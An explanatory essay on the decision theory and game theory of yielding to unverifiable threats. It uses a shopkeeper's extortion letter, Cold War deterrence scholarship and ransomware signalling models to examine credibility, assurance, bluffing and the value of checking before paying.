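# Whether to yield to threats from agents whose intentions cannot be verified

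## What makes an unverifiable threat hard to answer?

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they meet a demand, where the harm would not otherwise benefit the person making the threat. Two related fields are relevant to how to respond: decision theory, which is about what a single agent should do when outcomes are uncertain, and game theory, which is about choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Much of the classic work on threats dates from the Cold War and concerns nuclear weapons, but the same problem arises in cases small enough to work through with simple arithmetic.

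Suppose a shopkeeper receives a letter from a stranger who demands $1,000 and threatens to do $20,000 worth of damage to her shop if she does not pay. She cannot find out who he is, and the letter is her only information about him. The police cannot help her in time. Should she pay?

The target of a threat can yield by paying the threatener, or she can refuse. Yielding would cost her C (1,000 dollars), and the harm would cost her H (20,000 dollars). The chance that the harm comes if she refuses is r, and the chance that it comes even though she yields is s. She knows C and H from the threatener's letter, but she has no way to look up r or s.

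### Threats, warnings and promises

The definition above follows Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which most later work on the subject builds on. For Schelling, someone makes a threat when he says he will do something that he would clearly prefer not to do when the time came. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat because you would rather not do it, whereas telling him that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them anyway.

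Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, draws the line slightly differently. A warning informs the listener about her existing situation, while a threat is an attempt to change it. Someone who shouts that a rope bridge will break under you is warning you. Schiller concedes that someone who says he will push you off if you cross is harder to classify if he had already decided to push before he spoke. The shopkeeper faces a similar difficulty, because the stranger could write the same letter from different motives. If he hates her shop and would gladly wreck it, the letter is close to a warning with an offer attached, but if he only wants money, it is a threat.

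A promise is a declared intention to benefit the other side, or to spare it, if it does what the speaker wants. The letter also contains a promise, stated or implied, that the stranger will leave the shop alone if paid. A small game from Schelling shows why the threat is useless without the promise. The second player gets 5 if the first leaves her alone, and he threatens to cut this to 1 unless she makes a different move. Without a promise, his best reply to that move would leave her with 0, so she defies him and takes the 1. She has a reason to comply only if he also promises a reply that leaves her with 4.

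Threats also differ from promises in when they cost their makers money. A promise does so when it works, because its maker then has to deliver, whereas a threat does so when it fails. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case much like the shopkeeper's, in which Alice demands 1,000 dollars from Bob and can destroy all his money at a cost of 500 dollars to herself. Suppose that wrecking the shop would likewise cost the stranger 500 dollars, counting the trouble and the risk of arrest. He would bear that cost only if the shopkeeper refused to pay.

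Exaggerating a threat therefore wastes almost nothing, unlike exaggerating a promise. Someone who offers a reward of 5,000 dollars when 1,000 would have been enough wastes 4,000. The stranger who threatens 20,000 dollars of damage when 5,000 would have been enough loses nothing, provided she pays. Schelling did recognize that a bigger threat may need more expensive equipment to be convincing, or be too awful for anyone to believe, and that a threatener who thinks he might fail has a reason to keep the threat small. But a larger figure is no harder to write down, which makes room for Pascalian threats, where an enormous H is supposed to make up for a minute r.

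### What the shopkeeper would calculate

Options with uncertain results are usually compared by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. Utility measures how much a result matters to the agent, and it may not be proportional to dollars. Losing $20,000 might close the shop, which could be far more than twenty times as bad as losing $1,000. For simplicity, this example assumes that the shopkeeper cares only about money and that utility is proportional to dollars.

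Say she guesses that r is 10 per cent and s is 1 per cent. Refusing then has an expected cost of 0.10 × 20,000 = 2,000 dollars. Yielding costs her 1,000 for certain, plus 0.01 × 20,000 = 200, which makes 1,200. Paying comes out 800 dollars better, even though she thinks it nine to one that nothing would happen if she threw the letter away. (At some lower value of r, the break-even probability, the two costs would be equal.)

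The arithmetic is easy, but she made up the 10 and the 1, and those figures depend on at least four separate things she cannot check.

### Whether he can do it

The shopkeeper may doubt that the stranger is able to damage the shop at all. This is usually the easiest of her doubts for him to remove, because he can show her evidence, such as a copy of her key or a photograph of the stockroom. But the evidence can also help her protect the shop. If he proves that he has the key, she knows to change the lock. Schelling remarks that, similarly, a country may have to reveal so much to prove it has a potent weapon that it helps its enemy prepare a defence.

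Having the means to carry out a threat also does little by itself to make the threat effective. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling retells an episode from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks past the London police with nitroglycerin in his jacket and one hand on the detonator, and they leave him alone. The chemist says the explosive is no protection in itself. He is safe because the police believe he would set it off.

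### Whether he would do it after a refusal

A threat's credibility is the degree to which its target believes that its maker would carry it out. A bluff is a threat that its maker would not carry out. Once the shopkeeper refuses, the stranger can no longer get the 1,000 dollars. He can either spend 500 dollars wrecking the shop, which nobody will pay him for, or stay at home. If he cares only about money, he will stay at home. The shopkeeper can work this out too, so she has no reason to pay, and he had no reason to write to her.

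Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach this result in a formal model. Their threatener cannot commit to acting if the target refuses, or to holding off if the target pays. If carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, he cannot extract any money. But this result depends on the target knowing that the threatener would be worse off and that he has made no binding commitment. The shopkeeper knows neither, so the result does not show that the letter can be safely ignored.

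He might have made a commitment, a step that fixes in advance what he will do. Schelling's examples include the driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the threatener who hands the job to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. Such steps influence other people only if those people can see or infer them. Slantchev (2014), in a set of lecture notes titled *National Security Strategy*, makes the same point with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet Union fails to tell the Americans about its doomsday machine, which retaliates automatically. The stranger, by contrast, can tell her that he has already paid an accomplice who will act unless he hears otherwise, but she cannot see the accomplice. He is also anonymous, so he has no public reputation to stake on keeping his word.

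The person making the threat might also want to carry it out. Schiller points out that a sadist, or someone with poor control over his temper, makes a credible threatener because he would prefer to do the harm. Other people can therefore gain by seeming to be like this. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think that he might do anything to end the war. A shopkeeper reading a furious letter has to consider both that the writer may be furious and that he may be faking it to make the threat more credible.

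### Whether he would hold off after payment

The target also needs assurance, meaning grounds for believing that yielding will spare her the harm. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) states that the force of a threat is proportional to r minus s, where r is the probability that its maker would carry it out after defiance and s is the probability that he would carry it out even if the target yielded. A stranger who will smash the shop regardless therefore gives the shopkeeper no reason to pay, however frightening he is. If she put both probabilities at 10 per cent, she would expect to lose 2,000 dollars to damage whatever she did, and paying would only add 1,000 dollars to her losses.

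The threatener's problem is that r and s tend to rise together. If he convinces her that he enjoys wrecking shops, she will wonder why 1,000 dollars would stop him. Shavell and Spier also consider a threatener who gains from the harm. In their working version, they find that when the game has a fixed number of rounds, he carries out the threat and the victim pays nothing. In the last round, he will do the harm whether or not she pays, so she keeps her money. With no payment to wait for, he has no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

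Scholars of international politics have found the same difficulty in historical cases. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that their field has concentrated on credible threats and neglected credible assurances, although coercion needs both. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the tension between the two an "assurance dilemma" and uses it to explain why strong states, by his count, succeed in only about a third of their attempts to coerce others. His cases are attempts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. This is weak evidence about threatening letters to shopkeepers, and states also fail at coercion for other reasons, but the mechanism does not depend on the threatener being a state.

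The danger can persist even when neither side is acting in bad faith. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, and a prisoner who would swear never to inform on him. Neither can make the oath binding, so the prisoner remains in danger even though the kidnapper wants to free him. The shopkeeper might be in the same position if the stranger had to collect the money in person, since she could then identify him.

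### Whether he would come back

Suppose the stranger keeps his word. He takes the 1,000 dollars, leaves the shop alone, and writes again in the spring with another demand. He has broken no promise, but the first payment bought her much less than she thought, and he has learned from it that she will pay.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which uses threats to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which uses threats to make someone act. When the threat is "One more step and I shoot", the target can stand still and see that the threatener keeps his side of the bargain. A demand for a concession has no natural stopping point, so an army that tells its enemy to move back a mile must also convince him that it won't then want a second mile. Myerson adds that a target who expects further demands may rationally prefer to fight over the first.

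This raises the true value of C in the shopkeeper's sum but leaves s unchanged. If yielding now brings one more letter of the same kind, and she answers it the same way, yielding has an expected cost of 2,400 dollars, compared with 2,000 for refusing, assuming that a refusal ends the matter. Schelling's general remedy for mistrust is to divide a bargain into small instalments, so that neither side ever risks much on the other's good faith. That hardly helps here. She could pay 50 dollars a month for as long as the shop stays whole, which would give the stranger a reason to leave it whole, but he would then keep coming back indefinitely, as in a protection racket, more or less.

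### One letter and the habit of paying

On her first guesses, yielding is 800 dollars better than refusing. But even if she is sure that this stranger will never write again, she may do better to be someone who refuses, because extortionists choose their targets. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that giving in gives others an incentive to threaten you, so the real cost of meeting a demand can be much larger than the demand. If shopkeepers who pay get such a letter every year, and shopkeepers who refuse get one every ten years, then on the figures above paying costs 1,200 dollars a year and refusing costs 200. Those frequencies are invented, and whether a policy of refusal really keeps threats away is partly a question of fact, but they are consistent with her first guesses.

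So yielding may be the best choice in this encounter, even though a disposition to yield is not the best one to have. These judgements are consistent because the first takes the letter as given, while the second includes the letters that a disposition to pay would attract. They are hard to act on together because the shopkeeper has only one decision to make, and the letter has already arrived. If nobody will ever learn what she did, refusing costs her an expected 800 dollars and appears to deter no one. But a shopkeeper who pays whenever it is cheaper and nobody will find out is the kind of person the stranger hoped to write to.

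## When is it worth yielding to a single threat?

Suppose the shopkeeper could be certain that no other letter like this will ever come, and that nobody will find out how she answered it. She then has only two sums to compare. If she refuses, she expects to lose r × H. If she yields, she loses C for certain and still expects to lose s × H. Yielding is cheaper when C + s × H is less than r × H, which is the same as

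(r − s) × H > C

The left-hand side is the expected harm that her payment averts. (Here r means her estimate after reading the letter, which is itself some evidence about the man who wrote it.)

If paying would make her completely safe, s is zero and she should pay whenever r is greater than C/H. With her figures, this break-even probability is 1,000/20,000, or 5 per cent. A 6 per cent chance that he means it is therefore enough to justify paying, because she is buying protection against a large loss and can't know in advance whether she will need it.

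The stranger can lower the 5 per cent threshold without making his threat more believable. Asking for 500 dollars instead of 1,000 halves it, and so does threatening 40,000 dollars of damage instead of 20,000, provided the shopkeeper finds the bigger threat as likely as the smaller one. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists a related condition for extortion to work well: the target must have little to gain and a lot to lose by refusing rather than giving in. If the shopkeeper refuses and nothing happens, she is 1,000 dollars better off than if she had paid. If he wrecks the shop, she is 19,000 dollars worse off. She therefore breaks even when the odds that he carries out the threat are 1 to 19, which is the same 5 per cent.

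### Ellsberg's critical risk

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, analysed this choice as a small game. He was an economist who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and he had first given the text as a lecture on 10 March 1959. In his game the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish her. With the shopkeeper's figures filled in, her payoffs in dollars are:

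| | Stranger accepts | Stranger punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper resists | 0 | −20,000 |
| Shopkeeper complies | −1,000 | −21,000 |

The same reasoning works in utilities. Let a be the utility of resisting and going unpunished, b the utility of complying and going unpunished, and d the utility of resisting and suffering the punishment. Resisting has an expected utility of (1 − r)a + rd. If complying makes her safe, it has a utility of b. The two are equal when

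r = (a − b) / (a − d)

The numerator is the $1,000 she would lose by complying, and the denominator is the $20,000 she would lose if she resisted and were punished.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called a threshold of this form the "critical risk". In his example, Soviet leaders can launch a nuclear first strike now, or wait and risk an American strike. Their critical risk is the probability of an American strike at which they would be indifferent between the two. In the formula, waiting in peace replaces *a*, striking first replaces *b*, and waiting until the Americans strike replaces *d*. For a victim of blackmail, the critical risk is therefore the greatest chance of punishment she would accept rather than comply.

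Ellsberg wanted American planners to keep the Soviet critical risk high. If it was low, even an ambiguous warning of an American attack could make a Soviet strike look rational. A blackmailer wants the victim's critical risk to be low, because the victim will then give in on slight evidence.

The blackmailer also has to get r above that level. Besides commitment and apparent irrationality, Ellsberg's blackmail lecture lists two ways to do this. The threatener can put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, or he can leave the victim unsure which choice would be rational for the threatener. None of these has to convince the shopkeeper completely. If her estimate of r starts at 4 per cent, raising it to 6 is enough. Ellsberg conceded that the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, and concluded that successful blackmail is an art that logic cannot settle.

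### Paying someone who might do it anyway

When s is above zero, paying makes sense only if r exceeds C/H + s, so each percentage point the shopkeeper adds to s raises the r she needs by one point. Suppose she puts r at 12 per cent and s at 3 per cent. Paying 1,000 dollars is then worthwhile, because it averts 9 per cent of 20,000 dollars, or 1,800 dollars of expected harm. If she keeps r at 12 per cent but puts s at 8 per cent, paying averts only 800 dollars of expected harm, and she should refuse.

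Because r and s tend to rise together, a threatener who makes himself seem more dangerous can weaken the case for paying him. Suppose the stranger encloses photographs of another shop that he burned down for fun. She raises r from 12 per cent to 20, but she also raises s from 3 per cent to 16. The gap between them shrinks from nine points to four, so paying now averts an expected loss of 800 dollars instead of 1,800.

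(The rule needs a small correction when the harm would destroy the money the target might have paid with. Bob, whom Alice threatens in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, owns only 10,000 dollars. If he pays her the 1,000 and she destroys the rest anyway, he has lost 10,000 in total, not 11,000. Betrayal costs him slightly less than the rule implies, and he should pay when r is greater than 0.1 + 0.9s.)

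Recent research on coercion between states is largely about what keeps s high. Pauly gives three reasons, apart from bad faith, why a state might punish another that has done what it asked. The coercing state may have made several demands and attached the same punishment to all of them. It may have allies or a legislature that want more than it does and can inflict the punishment themselves. Or it may learn something from the concession that makes it want to punish. A shopkeeper could face the same problems if the stranger also wanted her to fire an employee, had a greedier accomplice, or learned from her prompt payment how much cash she kept in the back.

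Pauly argues that South African leaders in the 1970s and 1980s refused to give way on nuclear weapons because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. In Iraq in the 1990s, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. If he believed that, r and s were both close to one, and admitting the inspectors gained him nothing. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after British and American officials privately showed it how much they already knew, which made a confession less dangerous. These are interpretations of complicated decisions that surely had other motives too, but for South Africa and Iraq Pauly draws on internal documents and recordings of the leaders' conversations.

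He also describes conceding as a gamble, in which targets accept a bigger risk of betrayal when the threatened punishment is more severe. This follows from the rule, since the gap between r and s only has to exceed C/H, which shrinks as H grows but never reaches zero. The gap must be more than five percentage points for damage of 20,000 dollars, and more than one point for damage of 100,000 dollars.

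Pauly's account suggests that estimating s from how often threateners have betrayed people who gave in would be too optimistic. Targets mostly concede to threateners whose assurances they believe, so the record contains few deals with threateners who looked likely to break their word. A low rate of betrayal in past deals is therefore weak evidence that an anonymous stranger would keep a deal.

Cebul and colleagues tested some of these ideas in March 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied which country had stronger forces in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or later demanded more. Greater Chinese power made China's threats more credible but its assurances less credible. Keeping the earlier deal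 made its assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance.

The respondents were members of the public answering questions about a hypothetical crisis, and the assurance was mostly about whether China would make further demands, which is separate from s. But the researchers could vary China's power while holding its record fixed, which nobody can do with historical cases.

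### Ransoms and promises

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is much closer to the shopkeeper's case. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, recounts the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which hit 230,000 computers. The hackers demanded 300 to 600 dollars from each victim, but after a week only about 300 victims had paid. Many doubted that paying would get their files back, and they were right, since the hackers made little effort to unlock anything. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because some victims presumably had copies of their files or nothing on the computer worth 300 dollars. But Baltimore did cite distrust as one reason for refusing to pay a 76,000 dollar ransom in 2019.

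In these cases the harm has already happened. If the victim has no other way to recover the files, refusing means losing them, so r is one and the rule becomes (1 − s) × H > C, where 1 − s is the probability that the hackers keep their word. A victim who values her files at 3,000 dollars should pay a ransom of 300 dollars only if she thinks that probability is above 10 per cent.

An unverified promise is likewise worth accepting if the chance that the other side keeps it, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the cost. A supplier whom the shopkeeper has never met might offer her goods worth 20,000 dollars for 1,000 in advance. She should take the offer if she thinks the goods have more than a 5 per cent chance of arriving. The calculation is the same as for the threat, even though turning down the supplier, unlike turning down the stranger, leaves her where she was. If she might get the goods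 without paying, she should first subtract that chance, just as she subtracts s from r.

### Checking before deciding

Now suppose she could hire an investigator who would find out for certain whether the stranger would carry out the threat if she refused. If r is 12 per cent and s is zero, she would pay the stranger 1,000 dollars without the investigator. With him, she would pay only if he reported that the threat was real, a 12 per cent chance. Her expected payment to the stranger would fall to 120 dollars, so the investigation is worth up to 880 dollars.

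The value of a perfect check depends on how close the decision is without it. When r is above 5 per cent, she would pay without a check, so the investigator can only save her a needless payment, which is worth (1 − r) × C. When r is below 5 per cent, she would refuse, so he can only save her from a mistaken refusal, which is worth r × (H − C). The check is worth 380 dollars at 2 per cent and 500 dollars at 50 per cent. Its value peaks at 950 dollars when r is 5 per cent, the break-even probability.

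Real investigators make mistakes. Of 1,000 letters like this one, 120 would be serious and 880 would be bluffs. An investigator who is right nine times in ten about each kind would wrongly clear 12 serious letters and rightly clear 792 bluffs. If he clears her letter, the chance that it is serious falls to about 1.5 per cent, and she can refuse to pay. His report is worth 564 dollars to her. If he is right only seven times in ten, he would clear 36 serious letters and 616 bluffs, so a cleared letter would still have a 5.5 per cent chance of being serious. She would then pay whether or not he cleared the letter, so his report would be worth nothing to her.

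Checking can also change the better choice from refusing to paying. When r was 12 per cent and s was 8, she did better to refuse, at an expected cost of 2,400 dollars. Suppose that anyone who would wreck the shop after she paid would also wreck it if she didn't. If a perfect investigator reports that the threat is real, there is a two-thirds chance that the stranger will do the damage even if she pays. But paying 1,000 dollars still reduces her expected loss from damage by a third of 20,000, or about 6,700 dollars. She should therefore pay if the threat is real and refuse if it isn't, at an expected cost of 1,720 dollars. So the investigation is worth 680 dollars to her, even though it leaves her unsure whether he would keep his word.

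### Waiting and paying part

Investigations take time, and the stranger may act before she gets the answer. In the simple case, r is 12 per cent and s is zero. If a perfect investigation is free but would run past the deadline, waiting is still better than paying at once as long as the chance that he acts first, given that the threat is real, is below about 39 per cent. This assumes that he would accept the money late. Delay is a worse idea when the damage would be easy to do and the deadline is tonight.

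Delay alone can weaken a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a threatener may struggle to show that he is committed to a threat he can carry out only in the distant future, long after the conflict is over. If the stranger says he will wreck the shop in five years, he has to persuade her that he will still bother to do it then.

She could also offer him less than he asked for. Each extra 100 dollars is worth paying only if it cuts the chance of damage by more than half a percentage point, because half a per cent of 20,000 is 100. Suppose r is 12 per cent and paying the full 1,000 dollars would lower the chance of damage to 3 per cent, for a total expected cost of 1,600. If paying 500 dollars would lower it to 5 per cent, the total is 1,500 and she should offer 500. If 500 dollars would only insult him and leave the chance at 12 per cent, she would lose the money without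 reducing the risk.

Part payment works better when the threatener attaches a separate punishment to each demand, as Pauly recommends to states that want concessions. Suppose the stranger asks for 500 dollars to spare the windows, which are worth 2,000, and another 500 to spare the stockroom, which is worth 18,000. With r at 12 per cent and s at zero for each, paying for the windows averts 240 dollars of expected damage and paying for the stockroom averts 2,160. She should pay for the stockroom but not the windows. If he threatens to wreck everything unless he gets both payments, she can't protect the stockroom by paying for it alone.

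### When the loss would ruin her

All these calculations still depend on utility being proportional to dollars. Most people are risk-averse about large sums, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower average result to avoid the chance of a very bad one. A common model sets utility equal to the logarithm of wealth, so each dollar matters more as a person gets poorer. Under this model, if the shopkeeper has 25,000 dollars in all, her critical risk falls from 5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, so a weaker suspicion is enough to justify paying.

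That assumes paying makes her safe. With r at 12 per cent and s at 8, the calculation in dollars favoured refusing. On the logarithmic measure, she should pay if she has 25,000 dollars but narrowly should refuse if she has only 22,000. The worst outcome in the payoff table is to pay and lose the shop anyway. If she started with 22,000 dollars, that would leave her with 1,000, compared with 2,000 if she refused and lost the shop. So risk aversion doesn't always favour giving in, and a target close to ruin may have more reason to refuse.

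She is also unsure of the probabilities themselves. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that many people become cautious when the odds are very unclear, and act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they estimate. A shopkeeper like this might put r at 4 per cent, act as if it were 7, and pay. But she knows even less about whether the stranger would keep his word than about whether he would carry out his threat. If caution leads her to add three points to r, it should lead her to add at least as much to s, and then paying looks no better than before.

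## How much does a threat reveal about whether it is meant?

The shopkeeper's estimate of r should depend on what she believed about strangers before the letter came and on what she learned from receiving it. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, combines the two. She starts with the odds that a possible threatener is sincere, meaning that he would carry out the threat if she refused. She multiplies those odds by the chance that a sincere man would send this letter, divided by the chance that a bluffer would. If every sincere man would send it but only one bluffer in ten would, the odds rise tenfold. If every bluffer would send it too, the odds don't change.

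Writing "I will wreck your shop" costs a bluffer no more than it costs a sincere man, and both of them want her to believe it. Economists call costless statements of this kind cheap talk. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie, as when a passer-by shouts that the roof is on fire. But a bluffer does best by sending exactly the letter that a sincere man would send. If some oath or turn of phrase reliably convinced shopkeepers, bluffers would start using it, and it would stop being evidence. (She has no face or manner to read, either.)

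Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* describes the same problem between states. If making a threat had no drawbacks or risks, any government would be willing to make one, so a threat would reveal nothing about how serious the government was. For a threat to reveal seriousness, some drawback or risk has to deter less serious governments from making it.

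### Ruling out threats by backward induction

Game theorists can dismiss some threats without evidence about sincerity if they know what the threatener wants. Suppose the shopkeeper knows that the stranger cares only about money. He plans to wreck the shop if she refuses, and she plans to pay. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person can do better by changing only their own plan. If she refused, she would lose 20,000 dollars instead of 1,000, and his plan costs him nothing because she pays and he never has to carry it out.

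This equilibrium is odd because it depends on his being ready to do something he would not want to do when the time came. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, excludes such cases with a rule from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, which requires every player's plan to be rational at every decision point, including points the players never expect to reach. An equilibrium that passes this test is called subgame perfect, a "subgame" being what remains of the game from some point onward. Game theorists can find one by starting with the last decision and working backwards. Selten's rule excludes the stranger's threat, since after a refusal he would stay at home rather than spend 500 dollars on wrecking the shop.

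Zagare objects that much Cold War theory broke this rule selectively, treating leaders as rational when others were deterring them and as irrational when they themselves were threatening mutual destruction.

But subgame perfection gives a different answer if the last decision changes. In two of Zagare's games, a challenger can make a demand, a defender can concede or resist, and the challenger can then back down or fight. In both games, the defender would rather concede than fight. In the first, the challenger would rather back down than fight, so the defender would resist a demand and the challenger doesn't make one. In the second, the challenger would rather fight than back down, so the defender would concede and the challenger makes the demand. The games are otherwise identical, so a defender who can't tell whether the challenger would rather fight or back down doesn't know which game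 she is in.

### A game with bluffers in it

Suppose there are two kinds of possible threatener. Two per cent are sincere and always send the letter, while the other 98 per cent can only bluff. A bluffer gains 1,000 dollars if the shopkeeper pays and loses 250 if she refuses, perhaps through wasted effort and the risk of arrest. He gets nothing if he doesn't write. The shopkeeper knows all this but can't tell the two kinds apart. Paying would make her safe, so her break-even probability is still 5 per cent.

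If every bluffer wrote, only 2 per cent of letters would be sincere. The recipient would refuse them all, and each bluffer would lose 250 dollars. If no bluffer wrote, every letter would be sincere and the recipient would always pay, so bluffers would want to start writing. The only stable arrangement is one where some bluffers write and the recipient pays some of the demands.

Bluffers will keep mixing between writing and staying silent only if the two are equally good. If p is the chance that she pays, this requires

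1,000p − 250(1 − p) = 0

so p is 20 per cent. She will mix between paying and refusing only if exactly 5 per cent of the letters are sincere. If b is the share of bluffers who write, this requires

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98b) = 0.05

so b is about 39 per cent. Out of 1,000 possible threateners, all 20 sincere ones write and so do 380 of the 980 bluffers. That makes 400 letters, of which 20 are sincere. The letter is therefore some evidence, since it raises her estimate from 2 per cent to 5, but it raises it only to the point where she is indifferent. (Nobody has to toss a coin. One shopkeeper in five might be the sort who pays.)

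Bluffing is expensive for shopkeepers even though bluffers make nothing from it on average. Seventy-six bluffers collect 1,000 dollars each and the other 304 lose 250 each, so their gains and losses cancel out. The shopkeepers lose 80,000 dollars in payments and another 320,000 by refusing 16 sincere threateners. If bluffers could not write, shopkeepers would pay the 20 sincere threateners and lose only 20,000.

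The equilibrium changes abruptly when more than 5 per cent of possible threateners are sincere:

| Sincere share | Bluffers who write | Chance that a letter is sincere | Letters paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 39% | 5% | 20% |
| 4% | 79% | 5% | 20% |
| 6% | 100% | 6% | 100% |

At 6 per cent, she should pay even if every bluffer sends a letter. So she always pays, every bluffer writes, and she learns nothing from the letter. Each bluffer now makes 1,000 dollars because a small minority of senders mean their threats.

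Below 5 per cent, raising the penalty for failed bluffs leads shopkeepers to pay more often and leaves the share of bluffers who write unchanged. Suppose the police raise the cost of a refused bluff from 250 dollars to 1,000. At first fewer bluffers write, which makes the remaining letters more believable, so shopkeepers pay more often and bluffers come back. In the new equilibrium, 39 per cent of bluffers write, as before, but shopkeepers pay in response to half the letters instead of a fifth.

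The weakest assumption is that sincere threateners always send a letter. If wrecking a shop cost them 500 dollars, they would lose 200 dollars on average from a letter with a 20 per cent chance of success. To write anyway, they must want something besides money, or have committed themselves before they knew how rarely shopkeepers pay.

### What a bluffer would find hard to copy

A sincere threatener can try to stand out by doing something costly before he makes his demand. Suppose shopkeepers ignored any letter whose writer had not first spent 500 dollars on preparations. Bluffers would still spend the money, and by the same reasoning as before, shopkeepers would pay 60 per cent of the letters, although only 5 per cent were sincere. If the preparations cost more than the 1,000 dollars demanded, bluffers would give up, but so would a sincere threatener who only wanted the money.

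Preparation is the best evidence that a threat is meant when it is easier for a sincere threatener to show than for a bluffer. A man who has already broken into the stockroom can easily send a photograph of it, while a bluffer would have to break in first. But the photograph proves at most that the sender got in, and a bluffer might get a similar one from a former employee.

Governments prepare to carry out a threat by calling up reservists and moving troops. This costs money whether or not they fight, but it also makes fighting easier, so it can change what a government would do if the other side refused, as well as reveal it. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that such moves can be very effective, but that token ones fail and a powerful state may need to mobilise far more force than the issue seems to deserve. The expense can even persuade leaders that fighting would be easier than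 coercion.

A high cost of making a threat, or of backing down from it, deters bluffers, but a high cost of carrying it out makes the threat harder to believe. *Cheap Threats*, the book by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain that Sechser was reviewing, argues that drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made American threats less convincing by lowering the cost of force. Sechser reasonably objects that if force really cost so little, nobody should doubt that the United States would use it. In Sechser's reading, Muammar Gaddafi resisted in 2011 because he correctly believed that the United States would not send ground troops to Libya.

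Publicly staking a reputation on a threat makes backing down more damaging. The threatener loses nothing if the target yields, so the tactic attracts bluffers too. If the stranger would lose 600 dollars' worth of standing among other criminals by doing nothing, he would rather spend 500 wrecking the shop, so he now means a threat that began as a bluff. If his standing were worth less than 500 dollars to him, he would still be bluffing, but he would lose more if the target refused. He could also fake the stake by signing the letter with a feared gang's name, or by arranging for an audience that would accept his excuses.

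The threatener could instead hand the decision to someone more willing to act. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling discusses proposals to let military commanders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, partly so that an enemy would expect bolder decisions than civilians might make. But the threatener would then have less control. A commander might act by mistake, or after the enemy had given way, so delegation would raise s along with r. A threatener can also easily claim to have delegated the decision without doing so. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling remarks that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington at the time. He also thought the Soviets would find it just as hard to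 believe that an American president had left himself no way to reconsider.

Schelling's other answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener creates a risk of harm that he doesn't fully control. Suppose the stranger would never choose to wreck the shop, but he sends a violent cousin to stand outside it every night until the shopkeeper pays. If there is a 6 per cent chance that the cousin loses his temper and smashes everything, she should pay to have him called off. The damage would cost the stranger 500 dollars, so his expected cost is only 30 dollars, and he might take that risk even though he would never wreck the shop on purpose.

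Such a risk works only if it is real, and some of it may materialise before she can pay. If two of the six percentage points remain whatever she does, paying removes only four, and she should refuse. A bluffer can also exaggerate the risk, or privately tell the cousin to behave. Between nuclear powers, some of this risk exists without anyone arranging it. Schelling thought that even if President Kennedy had promised restraint during the Cuban missile crisis, he could not have ruled out that a single missile from Cuba would set off an all-out war. But leaders seem reluctant to add to the risk deliberately. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) argue in *Standoffs* that leaders prefer to keep control, and they found that nuclear states had not gambled in crises as theorists of the 1960s expected.

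### When the victim can't tell what the attacker has

Ransomware gangs often claim to have copied a victim's data as well as locking it, and threaten to publish the copy. Victims frequently can't tell whether this is true. A bluffing gang is unable to carry out its threat, rather than unwilling like the shopkeeper's bluffers, but the effect on the victim's estimate is similar.

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, modelled this as a signalling game, in which one player has information that the other can only infer from the first player's actions. The criminal tries to steal the data and succeeds with probability α. He knows whether he succeeded, but the victim knows only α. He then names a ransom and decides whether to send evidence of theft, such as a list of the victim's files. Sending it costs him less if he has the data. The victim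 can pay or refuse, but cannot negotiate.

If the victim refuses, she loses V in recovery costs, plus T in damage to her reputation if the data was stolen. If she pays, she loses the ransom and L in legal and other costs of paying. After seeing what the criminal sent, she estimates the chance that he has the data as μ, so the most she will pay is V + μT − L.

There are five equilibria, depending on the costs. In two, only real thieves send evidence, and in one of these the victim also pays criminals who send none, but only for her files. In a third, every criminal sends evidence and the victim pays. In the last two, no criminal sends evidence, and the victim pays in one and refuses in the other.

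Meurs and colleagues thought the third arrangement, in which criminals claim to have stolen data whether or not they have, was the most realistic. They set α at 0.6, V at 20, and T and L at 10 each, and assumed that evidence cost little to send. The victim would then pay almost 16. She would pay about 10 if she knew the criminal had nothing and about 20 if she knew he had the data, so liars gain at the expense of real thieves. Meurs and colleagues partly guessed these values, and they concede that neither side is likely to know them as well as the model requires.

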